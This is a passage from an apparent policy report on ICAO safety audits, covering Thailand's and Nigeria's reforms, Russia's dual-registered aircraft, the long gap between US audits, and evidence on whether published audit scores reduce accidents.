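In Thailand, most of the early pressure for reform came from other states acting on what ICAO's audit had found. The FAA had confirmed Thailand's Category 1 rating in 2001 and 2008, and Japan had let Thai airlines expand until March 2015, so the audit apparently exposed faults that others had missed or tolerated. Prayuth ordered the overhaul in the days after Japan blocked new flights, nearly three months before ICAO published its red flag. ICAO's confidential notice to governments therefore probably did more to start the reforms than publication did. The flag then kept up the pressure, because the two low-cost airlines could not resume their expansion in Japan and South Korea until ICAO removed it.

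It is harder to explain why Thailand's score kept rising after October 2017. The US rating still gave Thailand a reason to improve, and it also affected whether Thai airlines could add flights to Japan and South Korea, according to *Thailand’s Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*, from Thailand's Public Relations Department. But by then Thailand had a separate regulator with new staff and procedures, which may have kept resolving audit findings without much pressure from abroad.

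## Nigeria: how audit findings direct training and assistance

Nigeria's effective implementation score rose from 70.12 per cent after an ICAO audit in 2023 to 91.30 per cent after a validation mission in April 2026. The country began its reforms with a long list of unsatisfactory audit answers, and ICAO's regional office and a body shared by several West African states helped it correct them. ICAO had no open significant safety concern about Nigeria at the end of 2024, so the country did not begin its reforms under the kind of warning Thailand faced.

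### Whether the two scores are comparable

Both scores are for Nigeria as a state, although some press reports attributed the first to the Nigerian Civil Aviation Authority (NCAA) and the second to the country. The 2023 audit also covered the accident investigation bureau, for example. Before the 2026 mission, the NCAA's director general, Chris Najomo, told the air traffic and weather agencies that ICAO would assess more than the NCAA, according to the NCAA's *Najomo Advocates Inter-Agency Cooperation to Scale ICVM Hurdle* (2026). ICAO used the same scoring formula both times, and the NCAA (2026) lists all eight audit areas in the scope of the second visit.

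But the visits had different purposes. In 2023 the auditors examined the oversight system as a whole. In 2026 the team came to document "the evidence of progress made by Nigeria" on its corrective action plans, its leader said (allAfrica, *ICAO Begins On-Site Safety Audit*, 2026). The team could easily have missed a decline in practice on questions Nigeria had satisfied in 2023. The second score is therefore good evidence of how many faults Nigeria corrected, but weaker evidence that nothing else got worse.

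The team's first figure, given at the closing briefing on 22 April, was 91.45 per cent, according to NCAA's *Nigeria Records 91.4% in Aviation Safety Rating* (2026). ICAO's audit section still had to review the evidence, and Najomo expected the review to improve the results. By November the figure was 91.30 per cent, a drop equivalent to one question out of roughly 690. Based on that total, Nigeria corrected about 145 findings between the two visits and had about 60 left.

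### The supposed pass mark

ICAO sets no pass mark for its audits and treats a higher score as a sign of a more capable state. Aviation Metric's *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* (2023) nevertheless reported that Nigeria had missed a "required pass mark of 75%". The number probably comes from ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan, whose 2020–2022 edition set targets for all states of 75 per cent by 2022, 85 per cent by 2026 and 95 per cent by 2030. Nigeria had missed the first target, but so had many other states, and the world average was still 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024.

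New Zealand scored 70.05 per cent in its 2025 audit, almost the same as Nigeria in 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) said the audit confirmed that the country's safety system was "sound and effective", with no significant safety issues. The authority has an interest in presenting the result favourably, but nobody reported that New Zealand had failed. In Nigeria's case, even the NCAA later described the country's 70.12 per cent as below the global standard. Mistaking its score for a failure may have helped Nigeria, since a government is more likely to spend money on correcting a failure than on improving an average result.

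### What was wrong and what Nigeria did

In 2023, Nigeria's audit scores were lower for aircraft operations and airports than for legislation. It scored 90 per cent on legislation, 89 per cent on accident investigation and 84 per cent on personnel licensing, but only 62 per cent on aircraft operations, according to Aviation Metric. Aviation Metric also reported that training was the largest gap. Airports scored 57.5 per cent, with 53 audit questions rated unsatisfactory.

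The NCAA analysed the causes of the findings and wrote corrective action plans, which ICAO accepted. The NCAA then sent more than 100 inspectors of flight operations and airworthiness to Italy and Dubai for courses on special authorisations, which are permissions for demanding operations such as landing in very poor visibility. Some of the inspectors then did practical training arranged with Rwanda's aviation authority. The NCAA also bought software for licensing and medical records, but did not expect it to be fully working until May 2026, after the mission. Nigeria signed an agreement with the authorities for neighbouring airspace on how to handle traffic that crosses the boundaries.

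The largest recorded improvement was at airports. FAAN, the government's airport operator, gave a preliminary score of 95.16 per cent for this area in allAfrica's *Faan to Keep Momentum After Nigeria's Record Aviation Safety Score* (2026). FAAN's figures are consistent with a total of 124 applicable questions, of which Nigeria satisfied 71 in 2023 and 118 in 2026. If so, airports would account for 47 of the corrected findings, nearly a third of the total. FAAN upgraded infrastructure, trained staff and improved its documents. The NCAA certified or recertified all five international airports, a first for Nigeria. FAAN said only about half of Africa's airports have certificates.

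Nigeria probably paid for most of the foreign training itself, because the NCAA has its own income, including a share of a charge on airline ticket sales. A bill before the National Assembly would move part of that share to NAMA, the agency that runs air traffic control, according to allAfrica's *Reducing NCAA's Revenue Dangerous to Aviation Safety, Agency Warns* (2026). The NCAA says this would weaken its oversight and that NAMA is meant to support itself under the law. The NCAA is defending its own budget, but a government that moves money from inspectors to the service they inspect risks reopening audit findings.

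### How a finding becomes assistance

Outsiders can also use a state's corrective action plans to see what help it needs. ICAO's office for Western and Central Africa sent four experts to Nigeria for two weeks in September 2025, according to the NCAA (2025), and another team in February 2026, two months before the validation mission. The second team focused on licensing, flight operations, air navigation and airports, the four areas with the most open questions. NCAA's *Nigeria Steps Up Aviation Safety as ICAO WACAF ROST Arrives* (2026) reports that the team's leader, Kebba Lamin Jammeh, stressed that the visit was not an audit and asked everyone to be open. Officials who might hide a weakness from an auditor have reason to show it to an adviser.

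ICAO therefore advised Nigeria and then assessed it. Different people did the two jobs, and headquarters reviewed the final evidence, which reduces the conflict of interest. Having both roles within ICAO also helps in practice, because the advisers know what evidence the auditors will accept.

ICAO helps states apply its standards under a general policy called No Country Left Behind. In 2025 the policy covered 109 projects with 137 states and 12 international organisations, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. ICAO also trained more than 30,000 people, awarded 979 training fellowships and offered "iPacks", which combine guidance, tools, courses and expert help on one subject. These figures cover all of civil aviation, and many of the projects and courses had nothing to do with audit findings. ICAO's headquarters still only partly links its help to audits.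 In its 2025 paper on the future of the audit programme, ICAO was planning to use audit results to direct support to states with low scores in particular areas.

Donors give little to the funds meant for safety. The amounts below are in Canadian dollars.

| ICAO fund, 2025 | Received from donors | Spent | Left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Fund, for safety | 868,000 | 1,726,000 | 6,492,000 |
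| AFI Plan, for safety in Africa | 0 | 168,000 | 261,000 |
| Environment | 2,957,000 | 1,092,000 | 5,014,000 |

Without new contributions, the African fund will run out within two years at its present rate of spending. ICAO's regular budget also supports its safety work, and governments assist one another directly. But the need is large, as ICAO's auditors identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026).

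### Regional bodies that share inspectors

Training alone cannot give small states all the specialists they need. A country with two airlines may need a specialist in dangerous goods for only a few weeks a year, and cannot offer that person a career. Regional safety oversight organisations let several governments share such specialists, including in East Africa, Central America and the Pacific islands. One of these organisations, the Banjul Accord Group Aviation Safety Oversight Organisation (BAGASOO), lent experts to Nigeria before and during the 2026 mission. Nigeria is not a small state, so its use of BAGASOO suggests that even larger authorities lack some kinds of expertise.

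A government can delegate inspections to a regional body, but ICAO still holds the government responsible for safety. ICAO also warns that the government needs enough staff of its own to work with the regional inspectors and act on their reports. For example, if a regional inspector finds that an airline's maintenance records are false, only a national official can suspend the airline's certificate, unless the government has given the regional body that power.

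Governments also need to know whether the regional body is competent. ICAO began planning a way to assess these bodies in 2017. It first intended to recognise those that qualified, but later replaced recognition with a score. It tested the method on BAGASOO and two other bodies before the pandemic. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised programme, which examined the East African body on general criteria and airworthiness only. Assessment is voluntary, and the regional body pays for it. This is awkward for organisations that exist partly because their members are short of money, and ICAO says it will simplify the fees to make assessments more accessible.

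### What improved in West and Central Africa

ICAO's averages for West and Central Africa show which parts of oversight improved most between 2014 and 2024. The last column gives the share of the gap between the 2014 score and 100 per cent that the region had closed by 2024.

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 67.9 | 82.6 | 46% |
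| 2. Specific operating regulations | 55.3 | 77.8 | 50% |
| 3. State system and functions | 44.3 | 71.2 | 48% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 34.5 | 61.0 | 40% |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 45.3 | 65.7 | 37% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 39.5 | 58.4 | 31% |
| 7. Surveillance | 34.5 | 48.5 | 21% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 28.5 | 35.7 | 10% |

The region closed about half of the gap in laws, regulations and organisation, but only a tenth of the gap in resolving safety problems. The most likely explanation is that outsiders can supply some abilities more easily than others. A consultant can draft a regulation and a school in Italy can train an inspector, but neither can make a minister support that inspector when the airline at fault belongs to the state or to someone powerful. Surveillance also costs money every year, for travel and salaries, long after an assistance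 project has ended.

The figures do not prove this, because they do not separate the effects of assistance from those of governments' own work. Some of the difference may also arise because ICAO can credit a new law sooner than better inspections. The last three scores may still catch up, since an authority must train inspectors before they can find faults, and find faults before it can resolve them. But ten years is a long time to wait. The difficulty is also not limited to Africa, since the world average for resolving safety issues rose by only two points over the same period.

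The score for qualified staff measures qualifications and training, so it can rise even while the best inspectors leave for better-paid jobs at airlines. ICAO advises governments to offer pay and conditions that keep these inspectors, but this is only a recommended practice.

### Preparing for the questions

Najomo said in February 2026 that ICAO's audits were "not about scoring but improving safety", but Nigeria's government has paid close attention to the score. FAAN hopes the score will win Nigeria an ICAO award at the next Assembly. The aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, now wants at least 99 per cent, according to *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA* (Omobola, 2026). To reach that, Nigeria would have to correct all but about seven of its remaining findings, even if some of them matter little for safety.

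ICAO's team raised a significant safety concern after the April mission, even though Nigeria had just scored over 90 per cent. Nigeria has since resolved the concern. Keyamo mentioned the resolution when he commended NAMA, so the concern probably involved air traffic services.

In the same month as that commendation, Nigeria's air traffic controllers threatened to strike over failing communication and surveillance equipment. allAfrica's *Nigerian Air Traffic Controllers Threaten Strike Over Failing Equipment* (2026) reported their association's complaint that the government had announced approval to buy equipment but had not delivered anything that worked. Babalola's *Safety Concerns Grow As NCAA Halts Critical Training For Aviation Workers* (2026) reported that in October, aviation workers alleged that the NCAA had failed to carry out staff training it had already approved. Unions have their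 own reasons to make such complaints, and neither complaint shows that ICAO marked any question wrongly. But if the second is true, Nigeria cut back on training, its main weakness in 2023, within months of the mission.

Preparing for the audit questions can be useful, because an authority that certifies an airport to satisfy an auditor still has to inspect the airport. The preparation is most likely to be wasted where a document alone can satisfy the auditor, such as a manual for an inspection programme that nobody follows. Before ICAO began using new questions on safety management systems in August 2026, it trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that exist only on paper from those that people actually use. Serkan Simitcioglu, who has run the audit programme since early 2026, also wants to pay more attention to whether corrections last, and sees a need to explore time limits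 on old audit results.

South Africa has scored even higher than Nigeria. *SA retains position as seventh-leading country globally in civil aviation* (2026), from the government's news agency, SAnews, reports that the transport minister said ICAO had confirmed a final score of 94.99 per cent in September 2026, the best in Africa and the seventh best in the world. The score was 91.23 per cent in 2023. Yet *SA aviation deaths up despite safety oversight rank* (Kaiser, 2026) reports that deaths in general aviation, which includes private flying, rose by 243 per cent to 24 in the 2025–26 financial year. The total number of accidents fell, and a few crashes with more people on board can cause a jump of that size. The regulator has responded with more safety measures for general aviation.

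## Russia and the United States: auditing powerful states

Thailand and Nigeria both reformed their oversight after ICAO found fault with it. Russia and the United States have less to fear from a bad result. Russia has been under a public safety warning since 2022 over foreign-owned airliners that it refused to return. The United States went almost seventeen years between audits.

### Why an aircraft may have only one nationality

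When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing hundreds of foreign-owned airliners. Irish companies owned 515 of them, worth about $10 billion and registered in Ireland and Bermuda, a British territory. Western sanctions required the owners to end the leases. On 19 March the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which let airlines add aircraft leased from "unfriendly" countries to the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from their previous one. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that almost 800 aircraft had already moved. He said that if Russia returned them, it "would remain without aviation", according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). ICAO counted about 450, according to AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned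 Airliners*.

Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. Its registration can be transferred, but Article 19 requires the transfer to follow national law. Bermuda and Ireland remove an aircraft from their registers only at its owner's request, and these owners wanted their aircraft back. The old registrations therefore remained valid, and the Russian ones violated the Convention.

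The rule has a safety purpose. A state that registers an aircraft takes on safety duties, as Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council reviews dual registration of commercial aircraft by Russian Federation* explains. If a manufacturer discovers that a wing part cracks sooner than expected, for example, the state of registry must make sure that the airline inspects the part, and can suspend the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness if the airline does not. With two registers, each authority may leave the job to the other, or they may give contradictory orders. In early March Bermuda's authority suspended the certificates of many of the Russian-operated aircraft on its register, which left them without a certificate that other states had to accept. Russian airlines still flew some of them to and from Egypt, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka.

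### How ICAO came to warn the public

ICAO took about six months to get from its first enquiries to a public warning, and it did so without visiting Russia.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March | The Council asks the secretariat to clarify the situation with Russia |
| 18 March | ICAO puts information about aircraft with suspended certificates on a secure website and reminds all states to supervise foreign airlines |
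| 28 March | ICAO sends Russia a mandatory information request, asking how it makes sure that aircraft have left their old registers |
| 26 May | ICAO's review committee decides to confirm a significant safety concern unless Russia resolves the problem by 15 June |
| 15 June | ICAO notifies Russia and all other member states of the concern |
| 22 June | The Council finds Russia in breach of the Convention and refers the matter to the Assembly |
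| Mid-September | Russia's 90 days run out and ICAO posts the red flag on its public website |

The Insider's *ICAO red-flags Russia over flight safety* reported the last step. The others come from ICAO's paper.

The review committee and the Council made separate decisions. The committee considered whether the aircraft posed an immediate risk. The Council acted a week later, by majority vote, on evidence from 19 of its members. The Council also found that Russia had breached Article 1 by violating Ukraine's airspace, a matter unrelated to aircraft maintenance. The Convention does not define an infraction, and in 1999 the Council had agreed to consider reporting one only if "important considerations" were at issue. The Assembly passed a resolution on Russia's infractions that autumn.

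Combining a technical finding with a political one made it easier for Russia to dismiss both. The European Commission, in *Commission welcomes international condemnation of Russia for violation of aviation rules* (2022), described the double registrations as an attempt to get round EU sanctions. That was probably true, but it did not help ICAO present its concern as purely a safety matter.

### Russia's defence

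Russia's transport ministry rejected the concern and said flight safety remained high, TASS reported. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for that year's Assembly, calls the concern politically motivated and criticises ICAO for raising it without an on-site audit. In its last audit, in 2014 and 2015, Russia scored 80.69 per cent with no significant safety concerns.

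An audit visit would have added little, since the evidence was a published decree and the registers of three countries. A good audit score does not rule out a concern either, because a concern depends on immediate risk. Russia also cited its accident rate, which averaged 1.6 per million departures from 2020 to 2024, against 2.0 for ICAO's members. But a low accident rate does not make a certificate valid, and more than two of those five years came before the decree.

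Russia had a better argument about the wording of the public notice. Thousands of its aircraft have only a Russian registration, but the notice uses a standard text from 2012 that casts doubt on Russia's airworthiness oversight as a whole. Passengers cannot tell from the notice that the problem concerns particular leased aircraft, although other governments can.

Seventeen other governments, including China's, joined Russia in a 2024 declaration against "coercive measures" in aviation, particularly in aircraft registration. But in 2022, AVweb had reported that China barred double-registered aircraft from its airspace. China risked little by signing the declaration, whereas admitting the aircraft would have exposed it to legal and safety risks.

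### What has changed since

Russia has not returned the fleet, but its airlines have been paying to settle with the owners. They removed 43 aircraft from Bermuda's register in 2025, according to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026). Most belonged to the Aeroflot group, which by then had 303 of its 349 aircraft on a single register. The group had paid with its own money and loans. S7, another large airline, had removed 45 aircraft since 2022 but none in 2025.

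ICAO's warning was only part of the reason for these settlements. An airline that flies a disputed aircraft abroad risks having the owner seize it, and China's ban gave airlines another reason to settle. Still, a registration that other countries accept was evidently worth a lot of money to Aeroflot, even while the Russian government denied there was a problem.

The concern was still open in July 2025, when Russia asked the Assembly to rescind the 2022 resolution. It probably remains open in late 2026, since dozens of aircraft still had two registrations in January.

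Russia also lost its seat on ICAO's Council at the 2022 Assembly and failed to win it back in 2025. The four seats that ICAO added in November 2026 went to other countries (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*). States vote by secret ballot, so their reasons are unknown, and many may have cared more about the war than about aircraft registers. Without a seat, Russia can no longer vote on new standards, but a Russian nominee on the Commission still helps review them.

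### The seventeen-year gap in American audits

The United States scored 91 in its 2007 audit, when the world average was 56, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008). ICAO did not audit it again until July 2024, when it scored 89.08 per cent with no significant safety concerns, according to the FAA's *Safety*. The Air Current had already reported from an internal FAA meeting that there were no such concerns. At the time, politicians and safety specialists were criticising the agency over Boeing, a shortage of controllers and close calls at airports. The two-point fall means little, because ICAO changed its questions between the audits.

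The long gap, almost three times the old six-year cycle, could be the result of risk-based selection rather than special treatment. ICAO has chosen which states to audit by risk since 2013, and a state with a score of 91 is not an obvious priority. An average state can now expect a similar gap of about sixteen years between audits.

However, ICAO also considers traffic volume when choosing which states to audit, and the FAA calls the American system the busiest in the world. Botswana, with a tiny fraction of that traffic, received a validation mission in 2022 and a full audit in 2024. Botswana had something to gain from the attention, but other governments had far more reason to want a current assessment of the FAA than of Botswana, because the FAA certifies many of the aircraft their airlines fly.

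During the gap, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators criticised the FAA for how it had delegated certification work to Boeing. ICAO's auditors examine such arrangements: the critical element on surveillance includes a state's supervision of the people it authorises to act on its behalf, and by 2024 the FAA had more than 8,000 such people. In a 2015 audit, they could have questioned the FAA about delegation before the crashes. The audit may well not have prevented them, because auditors with hundreds of questions and two weeks cannot re-examine the design of one aircraft.

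Old scores can badly mislead foreign governments. In 17 of the 42 full and limited audits from 2022 to 2024, the state's score fell, by an average of 17 points, according to figures in ICAO (2025). The American score held up, but nobody outside the country could have been sure of that in 2023. Meanwhile, the FAA had downgraded both India and Thailand for weak oversight, years after ICAO had last checked the FAA's own.

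The United States also had advantages in preparing for its audit. It began in January 2023, eighteen months ahead, according to ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a set of slides in which American officials shared what they had learned. The officials had help from ICAO's regional office and ran mock audits with FAA staff who were qualified ICAO auditors, whereas a small authority faces the same questions without such staff.

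The Americans still complained that the auditors had only nine working days on site, asked for large amounts of evidence at short notice, and did not coordinate their methods with one another. When officials disagreed with an auditor's view of a question, no one on the team had the authority to settle it. A country with a few dozen officials would probably find such an audit harder to manage than the FAA did.

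### An audit programme that borrows its auditors

In early 2025, ICAO had 114 qualified auditors and specialists to cover eight areas and several languages. The Express Tribune reported that the audit of the United States used a team of twelve from ten countries, equal to more than a tenth of the roster.

Governments lend ICAO many of its auditors. Eight, including the United States, China, Canada and France, lend staff for long periods, and 31 lend them for shorter ones. A government could in principle withdraw its people after a bad result, though there is no sign that any has. Mixed teams and review at headquarters make it hard for one lender to influence an audit. Capacity is the more immediate problem. ICAO told the 2025 Assembly that experienced staff were retiring and that "zero nominal growth" in its budget limited hiring. Under that policy the budget does not rise with prices, so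 its real value shrinks. The plans for 2026 to 2028 needed 15 per cent more spending on audit staff, as well as voluntary contributions.

States made this worse by asking to postpone audits. ICAO acknowledged in its report on 2022 to 2024 that it had put off ten safety audits and related activities at states' request, despite steps to discourage postponement. The problem was worse in its separate security programme, where states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of audits. Many requests came too late for ICAO to prepare another country, so it lost the slot.

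ICAO now asks states for at least 120 days' notice to postpone an audit. If a state asks later without an exceptional reason, ICAO invites it to pay the costs that cannot be recovered. Other governments can read the reasons for each postponement. Under the current audit manual, ICAO can also send a mandatory information request to a state that keeps postponing its audit, and a significant safety concern may follow "if appropriate".

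A safety concern warning is a much stronger threat than reporting a refusal to other governments, because those governments may restrict the airlines of a state that receives one. But a postponed audit does not prove that there is an immediate risk. If ICAO used the warning mainly to punish uncooperative states, it would strengthen Russia's complaint that the process is political.

The threat would do little to get the six small or conflict-affected states that ICAO has never audited into the program. One of them, Dominica, joined ICAO only in 2019. ICAO has audited Afghanistan's and Iraq's documents but has not audited either country on site. So the countries missing from the record are mostly weakly governed states rather than powerful ones that refused audits.

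### The 2026 guidance on enforcing the rules of the air

In October 2026 ICAO's Legal Committee endorsed new compliance guidance that covers individual violations in flight, not audits. Under Article 12 of the Convention, a state must make sure that aircraft over its territory, and aircraft with its nationality mark anywhere, follow the rules of the air. It must also prosecute violators. If a foreign pilot ignores an assigned altitude and flies home, the state where the violation happened may need the pilot's home aviation authority to act, and may not know whom to contact there. ICAO described enforcement as "inconsistent", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*.

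Brazil and the United States asked ICAO to work on this in a 2019 paper, *Article 12 of the Chicago Convention*. The result is a guidance document and a planned online platform for authorities to notify each other of suspected violations. States may respond with fines, civil action or education as well as criminal prosecution. The Council still has to consider the proposals, and ATC News reported that the committee stressed they were non-binding. They should help authorities that want to cooperate, but they give ICAO no new power over an authority that doesn't, and states could still dispute whose duty it is to act when an aircraft has two registrations.

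### Pressure on a state, or information for others

Russia's case supports the view that audits and warnings fail against a state that can bear isolation. Russia would have lost much of its airline fleet by complying. The warning also added little to its isolation, because the United States, the EU and others had closed their airspace to Russian airlines months earlier. Thailand, by contrast, still had markets to lose when ICAO issued a warning about it.

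ICAO's findings can help other governments even when the state they are about ignores them. The FAA did not need ICAO's concern about Russia, because it had already rated the country below ICAO's standards by 21 April 2022, according to Airways. ICAO's notice of 18 March was more valuable to authorities without their own assessment programmes, because inspectors could use the aircraft lists to check arriving airliners. Even so, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka all let in aircraft with suspended certificates after that date.

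The American audit suggests that a powerful state can care about its results even when no foreign government threatens its airlines. Before the auditors arrived, US officials reviewed their corrective action plans from 2007, looked for weaknesses and acted to reduce the likely findings. This is their own account, but it is plausible, since the FAA judges other countries' oversight and would have been embarrassed by a poor score.

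On balance, audits of powerful states are useful mainly because they inform everyone else, so the gap between audits matters more than the lack of penalties. A government deciding in 2023 how far to trust the FAA's certificates had an ICAO score from 2007, before the 737 MAX existed. The value of audits to outsiders also matters for AI, because its leading developers are concentrated in two countries.

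## Whether published scores improve safety

States' audit scores have risen on average since ICAO began publishing them, and fatal accidents have become rarer. Neither trend proves that publication made flying safer. Governments may have improved their oversight for other reasons, and a better score may not prevent accidents.

### How far scores have risen

According to ICAO, the average effective implementation score of 159 states rose from 62.47 to 68.67 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Each of these states had at least one audit or follow-up after ICAO moved to continuous monitoring. ICAO gives an average of 67.71 per cent for all 187 states it has audited, which implies that the other 28 average only about 62 per cent. If the scores of those 28 have not changed since 2014, the average gain across all 187 was about five percentage points. ICAO also changed its audit questions during the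 decade, so the earlier and later averages do not measure exactly the same thing.

Repeat audits are a better test because they compare a state with itself. ICAO counts 89 cases from 2014 to 2024, with scores rising in 50 and falling in 39 (44 per cent). It nevertheless concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit. In the 42 full and limited audits of 2022 to 2024, the rises and falls almost exactly cancel out.

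| Period | Total of the rises | Total of the falls | Net change | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2024 | 50 × 20.76 = 1,038.0 | 39 × 15.34 = 598.3 | +439.7 | +4.9 points |
| 2022–2024 | 25 × 11.16 = 279.0 | 17 × 16.98 = 288.7 | −9.7 | −0.2 points |

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the ten-year figures leave out states with only one audit under continuous monitoring. Still, most of the decade's net gain probably came before 2022. The share of scores that fell hardly changed, but the average rise was only about half as large in the last three years. The pandemic may have interrupted inspections and training, or states may already have made the easiest improvements. A validation mission can raise a state's score between audits, because it re-examines questions the state has failed. The world average can therefore keep rising even when full audits find no net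 improvement.

Most of the ten-year gain was in laws, regulations, organisation, training and guidance. The average for these five critical elements rose from 62.6 to 72.1 per cent. The average for the other three, which cover licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues, rose only from 61.0 to 64.7 per cent, although they had just as much room to improve. West and Central Africa followed the same pattern.

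In both of ICAO's American regions, all three implementation scores fell. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the score for resolving safety issues dropped from 64.0 to 56.6 per cent, while in Eastern and Southern Africa it rose from 24.0 to 37.6 per cent. ICAO published states' scores the same way in both regions, so publication alone cannot explain the difference.

Accident investigation improved least of the eight audit areas, from 53.5 to 56.1 per cent. ICAO suggests that its late addition to the audits, in 2005, may have affected the result. But air navigation was added at the same time and gained 9.5 points. The weakness matters because people in aviation learn from accidents. Fewer than 46 per cent of states make sure that they finish and publish their final reports within a year.

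Publicity seems to motivate some governments. Oman rose from 60.47 per cent and 133rd place in 2020 to 95.95 per cent and fifth place, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. The newspaper could not have reported this ranking if the scores were secret. In *From audit to action*, Et'hemaj, the head of Albania's aviation authority, calls his country's score of 46 per cent in 2022 a "powerful catalyst" for reform. But he does not say that publication made the difference, and a confidential score that low might also have alarmed his government. Foreign restrictions and technical assistance helped bring about the improvements in Thailand and Nigeria, which makes the effect of publication even harder to isolate.

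### ICAO's chart of accidents avoided

To show that its audits have made flying safer, ICAO charts the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 against an estimate of how many there would have been without further progress. The estimate applies the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. If that rate were one fatal accident per million flights, the estimate for a later year with 30 million flights would be 30 accidents. If only ten occurred, the chart would show a gap of 20.

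Using the lowest rate was cautious, because an average rate would have made the gap larger. But the estimate still assumes that the accident rate would never have improved on its best year before 1999. Airlines have since adopted better systems to warn pilots of high ground, more reliable engines and better simulators. The gap includes the accidents these prevented as well as any that the audits prevented. ICAO acknowledges the contribution of technology and other safety measures, but it also told its Assembly in 2025 that the transparency of the audits had been "instrumental" in making aviation the safest mode of transport. The chart cannot support that claim, because it shows the audits' effect as starting in 1999, and states did not agree to publish their results until 2006.

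Researchers could make a fairer estimate by projecting the long-term decline in the accident rate from before 1999 and checking whether the actual rate then fell faster. A comparison group of unaudited states would also help, but ICAO has audited nearly every state. Because it audited them in different years, researchers could instead check whether accident rates fell earlier in the states it audited earlier.

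Accidents are probably too rare to be a good test of whether published scores improve safety. In 2025 there were 85 accidents on 38 million flights, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. At that rate, a country whose airlines make 50,000 flights a year would have one accident about every nine years. It could go a decade without an accident, or have two in a year, whatever the quality of its oversight. Even a continent's accident rate can change too quickly for better oversight to be the main reason. Africa's fell from 12.13 to 7.86 accidents per million flights between 2024 and 2025, according to BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports*.

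### Studies of scores and accident rates

Comparing many countries at once partly solves the problem of rare accidents. In *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, Spence (2013) compared states' compliance with ICAO's standards to their fatality rates in commercial aviation. States that complied more had lower fatality rates, and the result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

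*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities. It used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. Most countries have no air accident deaths in a given year, and a few have hundreds. Fatality rates were also associated with a country's GDP and population.

These studies are the best evidence that the audits measure something relevant to safety, but they do not establish that raising a score will reduce deaths. A capable government is likely to do well in an audit, and also to build good airports, train controllers and run reliable courts. Any of these could lower the accident rate without the aviation authority doing much. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of publishing scores, because a state's score would have the same relationship with its accident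 rate if ICAO kept the score secret.

ICAO reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) mentions evidence from a 2010 safety conference of a correlation between scores and accident rates, but does not give the size of the correlation. The 2013 edition calls the score a "leading safety indicator", meaning one that gives warning before accidents happen. To justify that term, ICAO would need to show that low scores in one period predict accidents in the next.

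The result also depends on which accidents a study counts. In 2010 the United States and Canada, with an average score of 93 per cent, had 3.3 accidents per million flights. Asia had a much lower average score but a slightly lower accident rate, 3.1 per million. Counting only fatal accidents reverses the order, since the United States and Canada had none on 10.6 million flights and Asia had nine on 7.6 million. One year is too little to prove anything, but a study of all accidents could easily reach a different answer from a study of fatal accidents.

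Accident investigations offer more direct evidence that oversight matters. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, IATA, the airlines' association, cited deficient state oversight as a contributing factor in 33 per cent of commercial accidents over a five-year period. Better oversight might have prevented some of these, but investigators usually find several contributing factors and cannot test whether an accident would have happened without one of them.

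Accident risk depends partly on how airlines are run. Khadivar and co-authors studied airlines in seventy countries from 1990 to 2016. Airlines with less qualified or busier directors had more accidents, and those whose chief executives stayed longer had fewer. The study also found that a country's regulation and law enforcement mattered. A state's audit score may reflect the quality of its regulation, but it does not show which of the state's airlines are well run.

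### What the American score missed about the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed a different limit of published scores. In both, flight control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA had approved the design and still had its ICAO score of 91 from 2007.

The score's age was part of the problem, but a newer one might not have helped much. ICAO's checklist covers delegated work, such as the certification that the FAA left to Boeing, but every question counts equally in the score. Suppose that 700 questions applied to the United States, ten of them concerned delegation, and the FAA failed all ten. The country's score would have fallen by only 1.4 points, to just under 90 per cent, and passengers would still have seen it near the top of the table.

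Weak supervision of delegated work is also a problem outside the United States. ICAO told the 2025 Assembly that more than half of the states that delegate airworthiness tasks now supervise the work effectively, but many still do not.

The two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 belonged to Indonesia's Lion Air and to Ethiopian Airlines. Both countries' authorities had relied on the FAA's approval of the design, as most countries do when they import aircraft. The scores of Indonesia and Ethiopia measure only their own authorities, so they could not have revealed problems in the FAA's work. A study that assigns each accident to the airline's home country would also count these crashes against Indonesia and Ethiopia, although a serious failure of oversight occurred in the United States. Accidents are therefore a weaker test of the scores, especially for states that import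 all their airliners.

### Errors in the public database

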